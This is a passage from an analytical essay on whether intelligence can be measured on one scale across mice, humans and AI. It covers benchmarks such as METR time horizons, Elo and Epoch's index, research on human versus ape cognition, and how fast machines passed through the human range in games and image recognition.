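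Psychologists find a single intelligence score useful because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is at best a correlation within one species. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody takes that alone as proof of general intelligence. Machines may not have a stable common factor either. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that the factors researchers extracted from language models' results changed within a few months, as the sample grew to include new models.

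The time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR, expresses an AI system's ability in terms of human working time. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If a system has a horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve each time the human time doubles, it will succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20 per cent of those that take four hours.

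Time horizons are measured in units of time, so they form a ratio scale, and one system's horizon can be ten times another's. That does not make the system ten times as intelligent, because a task can be long without being hard. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions, all of which must be right. Someone who gets each one right 95 per cent of the time will get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time, although ten additions demand no more mathematics than one. A long time horizon is therefore partly a sign of reliability. Zhou and colleagues record the time a competent person would need for a task, which they call its volume, separately from its cognitive demands.

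The time horizon also can't be measured on tasks that nobody can finish, because there is no human time to record. This will happen most often with the tasks that matter for superintelligence. The measure is hard to apply to animals too, since a mouse can't attempt a programming task and the problems it can solve would take a person seconds.

### Scores over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the researchers behind Genewein and colleagues' report, proposed a measure in 2007 that does not refer to people at all. It is usually written:

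Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, meaning a complete rule for how to act on what it has observed, and Υ(*π*) is its intelligence.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, each with its own system of rewards, and *μ* is one of them.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment.
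- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in *E*.

The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight, so one with a ten-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit program. This avoids the "no free lunch" problem by favouring worlds with simple rules, where learning is possible. The weighting is principled, but others could be chosen.

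Genewein and colleagues use the score as a theoretical ideal that makes intelligence a continuum, with AIXI at the top. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate it, because no program can find the shortest description of everything, and that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of two, three and five bits, and hence weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in them scores 0.250, just behind a second agent that earns 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and scores 0.256. If the second environment took five bits instead of three in another language, the scores would be 0.231 and 0.181, putting the first agent well ahead.

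A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so theorists often regard the choice of language as harmless. But a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the score because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That is a reason not to make a perfect score an engineering goal, but an unreachable maximum doesn't make the score a worse measure. The existence of a maximum causes more trouble for the claim about mice. The weights add up to no more than one, so the score can't exceed one. If people scored 0.2, no possible mind could score more than five times as much. On this scale, whether anything could be orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person depends on how low people score,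 which nobody knows.

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues have built a practical test from related ideas. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil explains that the test treats intelligence as compression, or finding a short rule that accounts for a lot of data. For example, a million alternating zeros and ones can be described in one line. He compares this to how astronomers reduced their records of the planets to a few laws. By his definition, a superintelligence would flawlessly extract the key features of data and predict everything that is predictable.

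The test asks language models to find such rules and to continue or generate short sequences. Newer versions of the models did worse than older ones. Zenil says this is because developers tune their models for tests that resemble human intelligence and neglect deeper kinds. Yet the same models were making progress in mathematics. A few months before the interview, an amateur had used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem in number theory. Zenil says that the systems behind recent proofs are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to software for symbolic reasoning. Even so, results got worse on the test while they improved in mathematics, so at least one of the two must be a poor guide to intelligence in general. A program that only searched for short rules might well beat both people and chatbots on the test.

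### Contests and combined benchmarks

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, measures players by their results against one another. If two players have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score in a game is:

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the ratings are equal, each player has an expected score of 0.5. If B is 800 points ahead, the exponent is 2, and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 per cent. That could be one win or two draws in a hundred games. After each game, the players' ratings rise or fall according to how far the result differed from the expected score.

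Elo is an interval scale, which means that only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change nothing. The system can measure gaps too wide for a direct match. If A scores ten times as many points as B when they play, and B ten times as many as C, then A is about 800 rating points above C even if they never meet. The calculation assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three can end up with the same rating, which doesn't show who is likely to win each match.

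The size of an Elo gap also depends on the contest. If a coin toss settles half the games, the best possible player can expect to win only 75 per cent of games against the worst, a lead of about 190 points. Longer matches widen the gap. A player who wins 60 per cent of single games is about 70 points ahead, but would win about 98 per cent of 101-game matches against the same opponent, a lead of roughly 670 points, with no change in either player's skill. An Elo lead describes two players in a particular game, so "800 points more intelligent" is meaningless unless the game is specified.

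The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group, applies a similar formula to benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results together. It can then compare two models even if no single benchmark suits both. An old model may score near zero on every new benchmark and a new model near 100 per cent on every old one, but models from the years between will have middling scores on both, which links the two sets of results. Genewein and colleagues call this method benchmark stitching and consider it a sound basis for extrapolation.

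Epoch set the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. Differences between scores are meaningful if the formula fits, but ratios are not, so a model scoring 300 would not be twice as capable as GPT-5. Each model gets a single score, however uneven its abilities are. Many of the tests could be given to people but not to mice or chimpanzees. Once a model gets nearly everything right on the hardest benchmark, its results no longer show how far ahead it is.

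### Levels of difficulty and speed of learning

Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of each question on 18 scales instead of ranking systems against each other. The scales include logical reasoning, modelling other minds, and knowledge of the natural sciences, and each runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A well-known test of whether someone understands another person's false belief might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, a language model, followed written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

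A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, provided that the question demands less on every other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would have lowered that percentage to below 40, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Adding other systems to the comparison would not change the score either, whereas an IQ or an Elo rating depends on who else is measured.

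Each system gets a profile rather than a total score, which suits minds that are strong in some abilities and weak in others. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. Across 15 language models, such profiles predicted success on unfamiliar kinds of task better than the rival methods did. That is some evidence that the levels measure something real, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "ground truth" for them. Whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4 depends on how well they wrote the guidelines.

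The first version covers only text, so it can't be used to test animals, but the underlying list of abilities draws on research into animal minds as well as psychology and AI. Researchers could write non-verbal tests for some of the same scales, or add levels 7 and 8 for stronger machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Speed of learning has a natural unit, such as hours or the number of examples, and mice, people and machines can all learn. But they begin a new task with different preparation. A child who picks up a new card game in five minutes has spent years learning language and other games, and a language model has read more than any person could. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and his definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but researchers would still have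 to estimate how much of each learner's preparation was relevant.

### The effort of building a mind

Yudkowsky originally argued for putting Einstein next to the village idiot because their brains differ so little in design. On this approach, the distance between two minds is the additional work needed to get from one to the other, measured in years of research, money or computation. These are all ratio scales with familiar units, and in principle anyone could place a mouse, a person and a machine on them.

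However, the abilities that were hard to evolve differ from those that are hard to engineer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. Measured by engineering effort, a grandmaster's chess is a lesser achievement than a cat's agility. Davis raised a related problem, that researchers know less about the processes that made Einstein exceptional because these are much rarer than the ones everyone shares. A small difference in the brain could therefore take a long time to reproduce.

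Effort also has no fixed relation to ability. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told Kelly that each additional level of ability in AI takes exponentially more computation and complexity. If each level takes ten times as much effort as the one before, a machine ten levels above people would take ten billion times the effort of one at the human level. Better methods also reduce the effort needed, so a gap measured in effort would shrink from year to year even if neither mind changed. Effort is useful for forecasting when a machine might arrive, but it is a poor measure of how far ahead the machine would be.

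### Which measures could test the claim

| Measure | What its unit means | Which minds it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | Rarity among people | People |
| Time horizon | Skilled human working time | AI systems, on tasks that people can finish |
| Legg–Hutter score | Expected reward, weighted towards simple environments | Any in theory, none exactly |
| Zenil's test | Success at finding short rules | AI systems, and perhaps people and some animals |
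| Elo rating | Odds of success in one kind of contest | Any that can enter the contest |
| Epoch's index | Odds of success on benchmarks, in arbitrary units | AI systems, and people in part |
| Demand levels | Difficulty of a task on one of 18 scales | AI systems and people, and animals if someone writes the tests |
| Building effort | Money, computation or years of research | Any, though evolution and engineering give different orders |

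No existing measure covers a mouse, a person and a machine together. Contests come closest to giving the comparison an exact meaning. Suppose researchers chose in advance a varied set of contests between people and chimpanzees, such as competing for hidden food, and found that people typically led by 800 points. They could then choose contests between people and machines that were similar in length and in how much luck mattered. If a machine led people by 800 points in nearly all of these, it would be as far above people, by a measure anyone could check, as people are above chimpanzees. Demand levels would help to show that both sets of contests required the same abilities. Mice would be much harder to include because few contests are open to both mice and people.

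Genewein and colleagues also put the claim in terms of human labour, comparing a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Nobody could measure such a long time horizon by having people do the work, but researchers can sometimes set a lower limit on it. If mathematicians have spent 500 working years on a problem without solving it, the problem takes people more than 500 years. It can still be used to test a machine, because a proof is usually far easier to check than to find. The estimate would be rough, since someone might have had the missing idea the following week, so a single success would show little compared with a long series across many fields.

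Demand levels and tests on long-unsolved problems could both show that machines had far surpassed people, but not whether they were ten or a thousand times more intelligent. Such multiples make sense for working time, computation or the odds of winning, and people who apply them to intelligence need to say which of these they mean.

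## What separates humans from other animals

A varied set of contests could show how far people are ahead of chimpanzees but not why, and the reason matters for the comparison with AI. If human brains simply do more of what chimpanzee brains do, machines that did even more could perhaps get similarly far ahead of people. If people are ahead because of an ability that chimpanzees lack completely, a gap of the same kind would require another new ability. And if most of the human lead comes from knowledge passed down by earlier generations, comparing one brain with one machine is misleading.

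### Degree and kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that there is "no fundamental difference" between people and the higher animals in their mental faculties (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). On this view, people have the same mental abilities as other animals, but to a greater degree. Many later researchers have supported this view by reporting that animals use complex tools, reason about causes, plan ahead, pass on customs and know something about what others want or see.

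Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue for a difference of kind. They accept that animals are good at learning how things look and where they are in relation to one another. But they think only people can compare relations between things that look nothing alike. Even a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Penn and colleagues believe the same skill lies behind several other abilities that they find only in people:

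- grouping things by the part they play instead of by their appearance;
- learning rules such as "noun, verb, noun", which work with any suitable words;
- explaining events by causes that nobody can see, such as beliefs and physical forces.

All of these require a mind to keep track of roles as well as things. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts in different roles. Computer programs handle symbols this way, and Penn and colleagues think that human brains come much closer to doing so than any other animal's.

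Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli disagree with Darwin less than their title suggests. Penn's slides *why are we so odd?!* (2011) quote Darwin as calling the difference between human and ape minds "enormous". Darwin thought the difference would still be immense even if an ape had improved as much as dogs have over wolves. In a reply to critics, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) concluded that their view was closer to Darwin's than to those of many contemporaries.

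They also accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so the human mind must have developed through intermediate forms. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a published commentary, attributes the apparent break to the extinction of the species most closely related to us. If they were still alive, we might see a series of small steps from ape to human. The overall difference between apes and humans would be just as great, though, so a difference of degree can still be a large one.

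### How animals judge that two things match

Much of the case that humans differ from other animals in kind comes from experiments on whether animals can recognize sameness. In the usual test, an animal learns to respond one way when two objects match and another way when they differ. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have passed. In a harder version, the experimenter shows a pair such as AA, and the animal has to choose BB over CD because BB also matches. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this version.

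Penn and colleagues argue that an animal can pass either test without any concept of sameness, just by noticing how varied each display looks. Measured in bits, the variety is zero for sixteen identical icons, 4 for sixteen different icons, and only 1 for two different icons. An animal that relied on variety would therefore find large displays easy and small ones hard. Pigeons and baboons do find the ordinary test much easier with sixteen items than with two.

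An experiment with two baboons and two people showed the pattern more clearly. All four learned the harder test with sixteen icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same" as well as before, because the variety among the icons remained zero, but they fell to chance on "different", where the variety had dropped from 4 bits to 1. In another study, baboons that had already passed a test of sameness had to learn to treat two foods as the same kind of thing. They needed another 14,576 trials on average to reach 80 per cent correct, far more than they should have needed if they already had a general idea of sameness.

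The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy came from a chimpanzee called Sarah, who seemed to understand that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also completed analogies between shapes, but later tests with shapes showed that she was counting how many features changed and ignoring which ones. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. By 2008 nobody had repeated her result with household objects such as the padlock and key.

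These findings show that animals often succeed by simpler means than their trainers supposed. Penn and colleagues go further and claim "compelling evidence of an absence" of the human ability. That claim is harder to establish, because an animal that uses an available shortcut might have managed without it. The people in such experiments also have years of experience with language, which the animals usually lack. A sharp difference in results could therefore come from differences in brains, upbringing or both.

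### The same tests for children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children to find out which abilities set people apart. The children were two and a half, an age chosen because they had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger, and six were social. If people just have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about as much on both kinds of task.

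| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Adding two quantities | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a hint about where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
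| Pointing to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children were far ahead on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong evidence that people evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills later give them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge.

The averages depend heavily on two tasks. Learning by watching had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on that score falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The stick task had a single trial, and the chimpanzees' success at it hid the children's lead on the other three tasks about cause and effect. Without the stick task, the children would be about five points ahead on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive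 human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The tests may also have been unfair, because human experimenters designed and ran them, so the children were dealing with their own species. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered. The subjects' ages are a bigger problem for the wider conclusion. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. A general human advantage could appear later, as it plainly does by the time people can do algebra.

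### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In a well-known experiment from the same year, a chimpanzee did better than people on a memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, showed five numerals scattered across a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, then covered them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students became less accurate as the time shortened. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu did not, and he was clearly more accurate than the students at the two shorter times.

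Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. But Ayumu, one of the young chimpanzees, had a long history of training with numerals and then ten sessions of 50 trials at each task setting, while the adults he was compared with, who were students, had one session each. Ayumu's mother, who was also experienced with numerals, did worse than the students' average.

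Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that with practice, two people matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79 per cent at the shortest display time. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students with the numerals visible for 650 milliseconds. By the end of training, the students scored 100 and 98 per cent, and they had also improved at the shortest display time with hardly any practice at it. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) nevertheless still repeats the original claim, giving superior working memory as an example of what chimpanzees do better than people.

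Broader evidence, however, suggests that adult humans have more working memory than chimpanzees. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reviews many experiments and estimates that a chimpanzee can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of about seven for an adult human. It puts chimpanzees at the level of four- or five-year-old children. Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports a result closer to that of seven-year-olds, on a task that needed little training. On either estimate, the difference between chimpanzees and adult humans is one of degree, and it is not obviously large enough to explain how humans came to develop physics and build cities.

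### How more capacity could produce new abilities

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people have a greater general capacity for information than other animals, and that this difference may be enough to explain human intelligence. By capacity they mean how much the brain can store and pass between its systems for memory, learning and reasoning in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability such as grammar or understanding other minds. Supporters of these theories each choose a different ability, and one that explains language may do little to explain mathematics or toolmaking.

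A small increase in capacity can make the difference between failing at a task and mastering it. Suppose an animal hears the repeating sounds A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B and tries to predict the next one. If it remembers only the last sound, it can do no better than chance, however many examples it hears, because A and B are equally likely to follow an A. If it remembers the last two, it can be right every time, because B always follows AA or AB, and A always follows BB or BA.

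The same reasoning could explain the break that Penn and colleagues describe. Comparing a bird and its nest with a dog and its doghouse involves four things and two relations. An animal that can hold only two or three items in memory can't hold both pairs, unless it reduces each pair to a single impression such as "varied" or "not varied", which is roughly what the baboons seem to have done. Some psychologists put the human limit nearer four than seven when people can't group items, but four is enough for an analogy. Darwin and his critics could then both be right, because a difference of degree in memory would produce a difference of kind in reasoning.

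If capacity is what separates humans from other animals, other species should partly succeed at skills thought to be uniquely human, and fail as the tasks get more complex. Cantlon and Piantadosi report this pattern in many areas. In one study of imitation, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages of opening a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the third. People also do better than other primates at simple tasks that don't involve language or understanding other minds. For instance, they remember objects for longer and learn faster from examples.

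The study of children and apes is harder to explain by capacity. If Read and colleagues are right, children of two and a half have less working memory than a grown chimpanzee. If capacity alone mattered, the children should have done worse than the chimpanzees, but they were more than eight times as likely to solve a problem after watching someone. Working memory is only part of what Cantlon and Piantadosi mean by capacity, and a year of talking may have helped the children. But the result suggests that something more specific also draws human children to learn from others.

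### Counting neurons

The capacity theory has the advantage of a plausible biological cause. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, but size is a poor guide to the number of neurons because they can be packed more or less tightly. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number by breaking brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples.

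The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and reasoning. A chimpanzee has perhaps 6 or 7 billion in its cortex. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. People therefore have more cortical neurons than either elephants or chimpanzees, as we would expect from what the three species can do. These counts also suggest that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain rather than a new kind of organ.

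Cantlon and Piantadosi note that the number of cortical neurons predicts how well various species resist impulses and judge quantities. Evolution could also change this number fairly easily, since it depends on how long the cortex produces neurons before birth, and that period is longer in people than in other primates. If neuron density matters, that would also explain why crows and their relatives, with much smaller brains, do about as well as monkeys and apes on many tests.

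The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, doesn't fit this pattern. Researchers have estimated that its cortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. They used a different method, examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. If the whale's count is even roughly right, having many cortical neurons is not enough to produce human abilities, and the way neurons are connected or the speed of signals between them must matter too.

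Pilot whales may also be cleverer than anyone has been able to show. A whale has no hands and can't light a fire, so even a very capable one could not build tools for its descendants to improve. This makes it hard to tell whether whales lack the intelligence to develop such tools or only the opportunity. The same doubt applies to any attempt to infer a ratio of intelligence, or an amount of computer power, from a ratio of neurons.

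### What groups accumulate

Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, doubts that individual brains explain most of humans' lead over other animals. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his view that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) also traces vaccines and air travel to this shared knowledge rather than to innate brainpower. Penn and colleagues quote the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, who concluded that if a child grew up alone on a desert island, its cognitive skills as an adult "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes.

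Nobody could run that experiment, so the claim remains a conjecture. But some abilities that look like part of human nature do depend on culture. For example, only humans have exact concepts of numbers, and studies across cultures found that these concepts depend on having words for numbers, which some languages lack. Researchers had long assumed that everyone could form such concepts.

A simple model shows how much a group could gain by passing knowledge on. Suppose a group makes ten useful discoveries in each generation, and its children learn 90 per cent of what their parents knew. Its knowledge will grow until it reaches 100 discoveries, when the group forgets ten per generation, as many as it makes. If the children learn 99 per cent instead, the total levels off at 1,000. The second group is only slightly better at learning and no more inventive, but it ends up knowing ten times as much.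 Someone who studied one adult from each group might wrongly attribute the whole difference to intelligence.

The model also helps explain why the children's success at learning by watching might matter so much. A species that copies badly loses its discoveries and has to keep making them again. People needed to evolve brains that could learn about a boat or a calendar from those who already had one, rather than brains that could invent one.

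Penn and colleagues object that the difference between human and animal minds is too deep for culture and language alone to explain. The apes Herrmann and colleagues studied had grown up in close contact with people and still learned little by watching them. Something about the human brain must therefore let people take part in a culture that apes can't join. Henrich's account, like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tools, explains the difference between modern and prehistoric people better than it explains why the process began in our species.

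These explanations can also be combined. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that cultural theorists already rely on general learning and memory to explain much of how people absorb knowledge. Laland and Seed call the subject "poorly understood" in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (*Annual Review of Psychology*, 2021). Their work also supports the possibility that humans are unique only in how they combine abilities that other species have separately.

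### Skills that animals learn but do not invent

Many scientists used to think that only people could learn skills too complex for an individual to invent. Two experiments published in 2024 weakened that claim. In one, Alice Bridges and her colleagues built a box that bumblebees could open only by pushing one tab out of the way and then pushing another to reach sugar water. Untrained bees never solved it on their own, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. But about a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

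Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that released food after a sequence of actions. None of them worked it out in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others later learned the skill.

In both experiments, people designed the puzzle and trained the first animal to solve it. The results show that animals can learn more from others than they discover alone, but not that bees or chimpanzees would have developed such a skill themselves by improving on one another's work over generations. Learning from others in this way is one ingredient of cumulative culture.

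Wild animals provide better examples of accumulation. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whales' songs spread between groups and become more complex over time, and that chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years and perhaps millions. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compare human culture with animal cultures and with other ways that parents influence their young. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to people, so neither is likely to explain human dominance. They think human culture is unique in being open-ended, meaning that it can go on producing new things without reaching a limit. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) raised a similar question, and researchers still debate what is distinctive about human culture.

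In the model of discoveries, accurate copying only raised the level at which knowledge stopped growing. To remove the limit, discoveries have to lead to further discoveries. If each generation finds five new things for every hundred it already knows and forgets one, its knowledge keeps growing by 4 per cent a generation. After 100 generations it will know about 50 times as much. A chimpanzee that catches termites with a stick might think of a slightly better stick, but a person who has a wheel can go on to invent carts, pulleys, gears and mills.

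Open-ended cultural growth probably still requires a mind that can see a new use for a wheel, which is close to what Penn and colleagues mean by separating a thing's role from its appearance. So open-ended culture may result from a mental difference, which would still be the cause of the gap between humans and other animals.

### What the explanations imply for machines

If Penn and colleagues are right, the decisive step from animal to human minds was gaining the ability to reason about roles and relations of any sort. A machine that gained this ability would have taken the same step. Their theory gives no reason to expect another such step, but doesn't rule one out. Deutsch's claim that human minds are universal would rule one out, but it is a stronger claim and needs its own defence.

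Vinding makes a similar argument about human achievements. He thinks that going from no science to some science, or from no accumulated technology to some, was a "zero-to-one" change that nothing can repeat. In biology, for example, he argues that later improvements can't match the step from having no theory of evolution to having one. He is right about these particular steps, since each can happen only once. But every new ability starts at zero, and people before the invention of writing could have made the same argument about speech.

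The capacity theory gives the most support to the idea of a large gap above people. If a few extra items of working memory let our ancestors learn rules that apes can't, a machine with room for hundreds might learn rules that people can't. Computers already store far more than that and still don't surpass people in every kind of reasoning, but capacity in Cantlon and Piantadosi's sense also includes how well information moves between memory, learning and inference. Researchers could look for such rules by giving people and machines patterns in which each item depends on a growing number of earlier ones. If machines kept finding the rule long after people were doing no better than chance, and people could not follow the explanation, that would be evidence for a difference of kind.

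Vinding concludes from the cultural account that a better brain in a single machine would not bring anything like the human lead over chimpanzees, because that lead took thousands of years and a whole society to build. His *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that companies such as Intel were already superhuman networks of people and computers. Intel used its latest chips to design better ones, yet its growth slowed as it got larger.

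Unlike early humans, a new AI system can learn from the writing that people have already accumulated, so it begins with much of what took them thousands of years to learn. Unlike human engineers, it can also be copied, and its copies can pass on what they learn without error, which in the model means that nothing is forgotten. The cultural account therefore gives considerable reason to expect a great deal from a large population of connected AI systems, though little reason to fear a brilliant one in isolation.

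In 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI safe, argued against using human evolution as a precedent for a sudden jump in AI. Some writers cite it as one because brains grew by a modest factor and a species that had been much like other apes took over the planet. Christiano replied that evolution had selected the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans for surviving and reproducing as apes, not for inventing technology or doing science, so their technological ability was far below what a similar brain could have had. Once that ability began to be useful, small changes could improve it enormously.

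AI developers, by contrast, want useful abilities from the beginning and have reason to sell a weak version before a strong one exists, so they are less likely to miss such an easy improvement. Christiano therefore expected AI to improve more steadily than our ancestors did, even if it improved fast. The argument is weaker if developers, too, are aiming at something slightly different from what matters. Language models, for instance, are trained largely to predict the next word, and a change of method could suddenly release abilities that such training had neglected.

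Christiano's argument is about how suddenly a gap might open, not how wide it could become. If anything, it makes a very wide gap more plausible because, as Chalmers argued, evolution was not optimizing for intelligence and so is unlikely to have come close to the limit.

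## How quickly machines have passed through the human range

The history of AI offers a way to check Yudkowsky's diagram without measuring intelligence on a scale. If the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a very long line, as the diagram shows, a steadily improving machine should spend most of its time below the human range, pass through it quickly and keep improving. If they are far apart, the machine should spend years being better than some people and worse than others.

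The time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on both how wide the range is and how fast the machine is improving. A machine that went from beginner to champion in two years might have crossed a narrow range at an ordinary pace or a wide range very fast. Comparing the time it spent within the human range with the time it spent below and above it helps distinguish these cases.

### Similar brains and broken cars

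In his essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that the distance between the two men is tiny "in the space of brain designs", but he did not forecast how quickly AI would cross it. Readers such as Alexander inferred from this that engineers who could build one of these minds would soon be able to build the other.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are very alike but thinks it doesn't follow that machines will pass quickly through the human range. The cleverest people may just have better copies of the same design as everyone else. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have broken fuel tanks, which can be fixed in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. A car built from scratch that reaches two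 miles an hour may need two more centuries of development to match the fast ones, even though the similar cars in the yard might lead its builder to expect quick progress.

Her other argument concerns harmful mutations. Suppose each generation adds one per person, and natural selection removes 1 per cent of those already present. The two effects balance when people carry about 100 each, and by chance most people will have between 80 and 120. If these mutations impair thinking, people will vary in intelligence no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. Engineers can therefore infer very little from this variation about how much work they have ahead.

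Grace's argument removes a reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that they will cross it slowly. A commenter asked whether computers might also improve by becoming better copies of one design. She answered that it would be strange for researchers to have a good design but only broken versions of it. That is less strange now, because developers often improve language models by training larger ones of much the same design on more data.

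### Games and photographs

Three days later, Grace (2015) turned to more direct evidence in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. AI Impacts, the research project she writes for, later compiled histories of how long machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks. The table gives its estimates as of 2020.

| Task | First attempt to human beginner | Beginner to best human | Further progress by 2020 |
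|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) | at least 14 years |
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, until perfect play |
| Go | up to 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | at least 3 years |
| Recognising photographs | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | at least 5 years |

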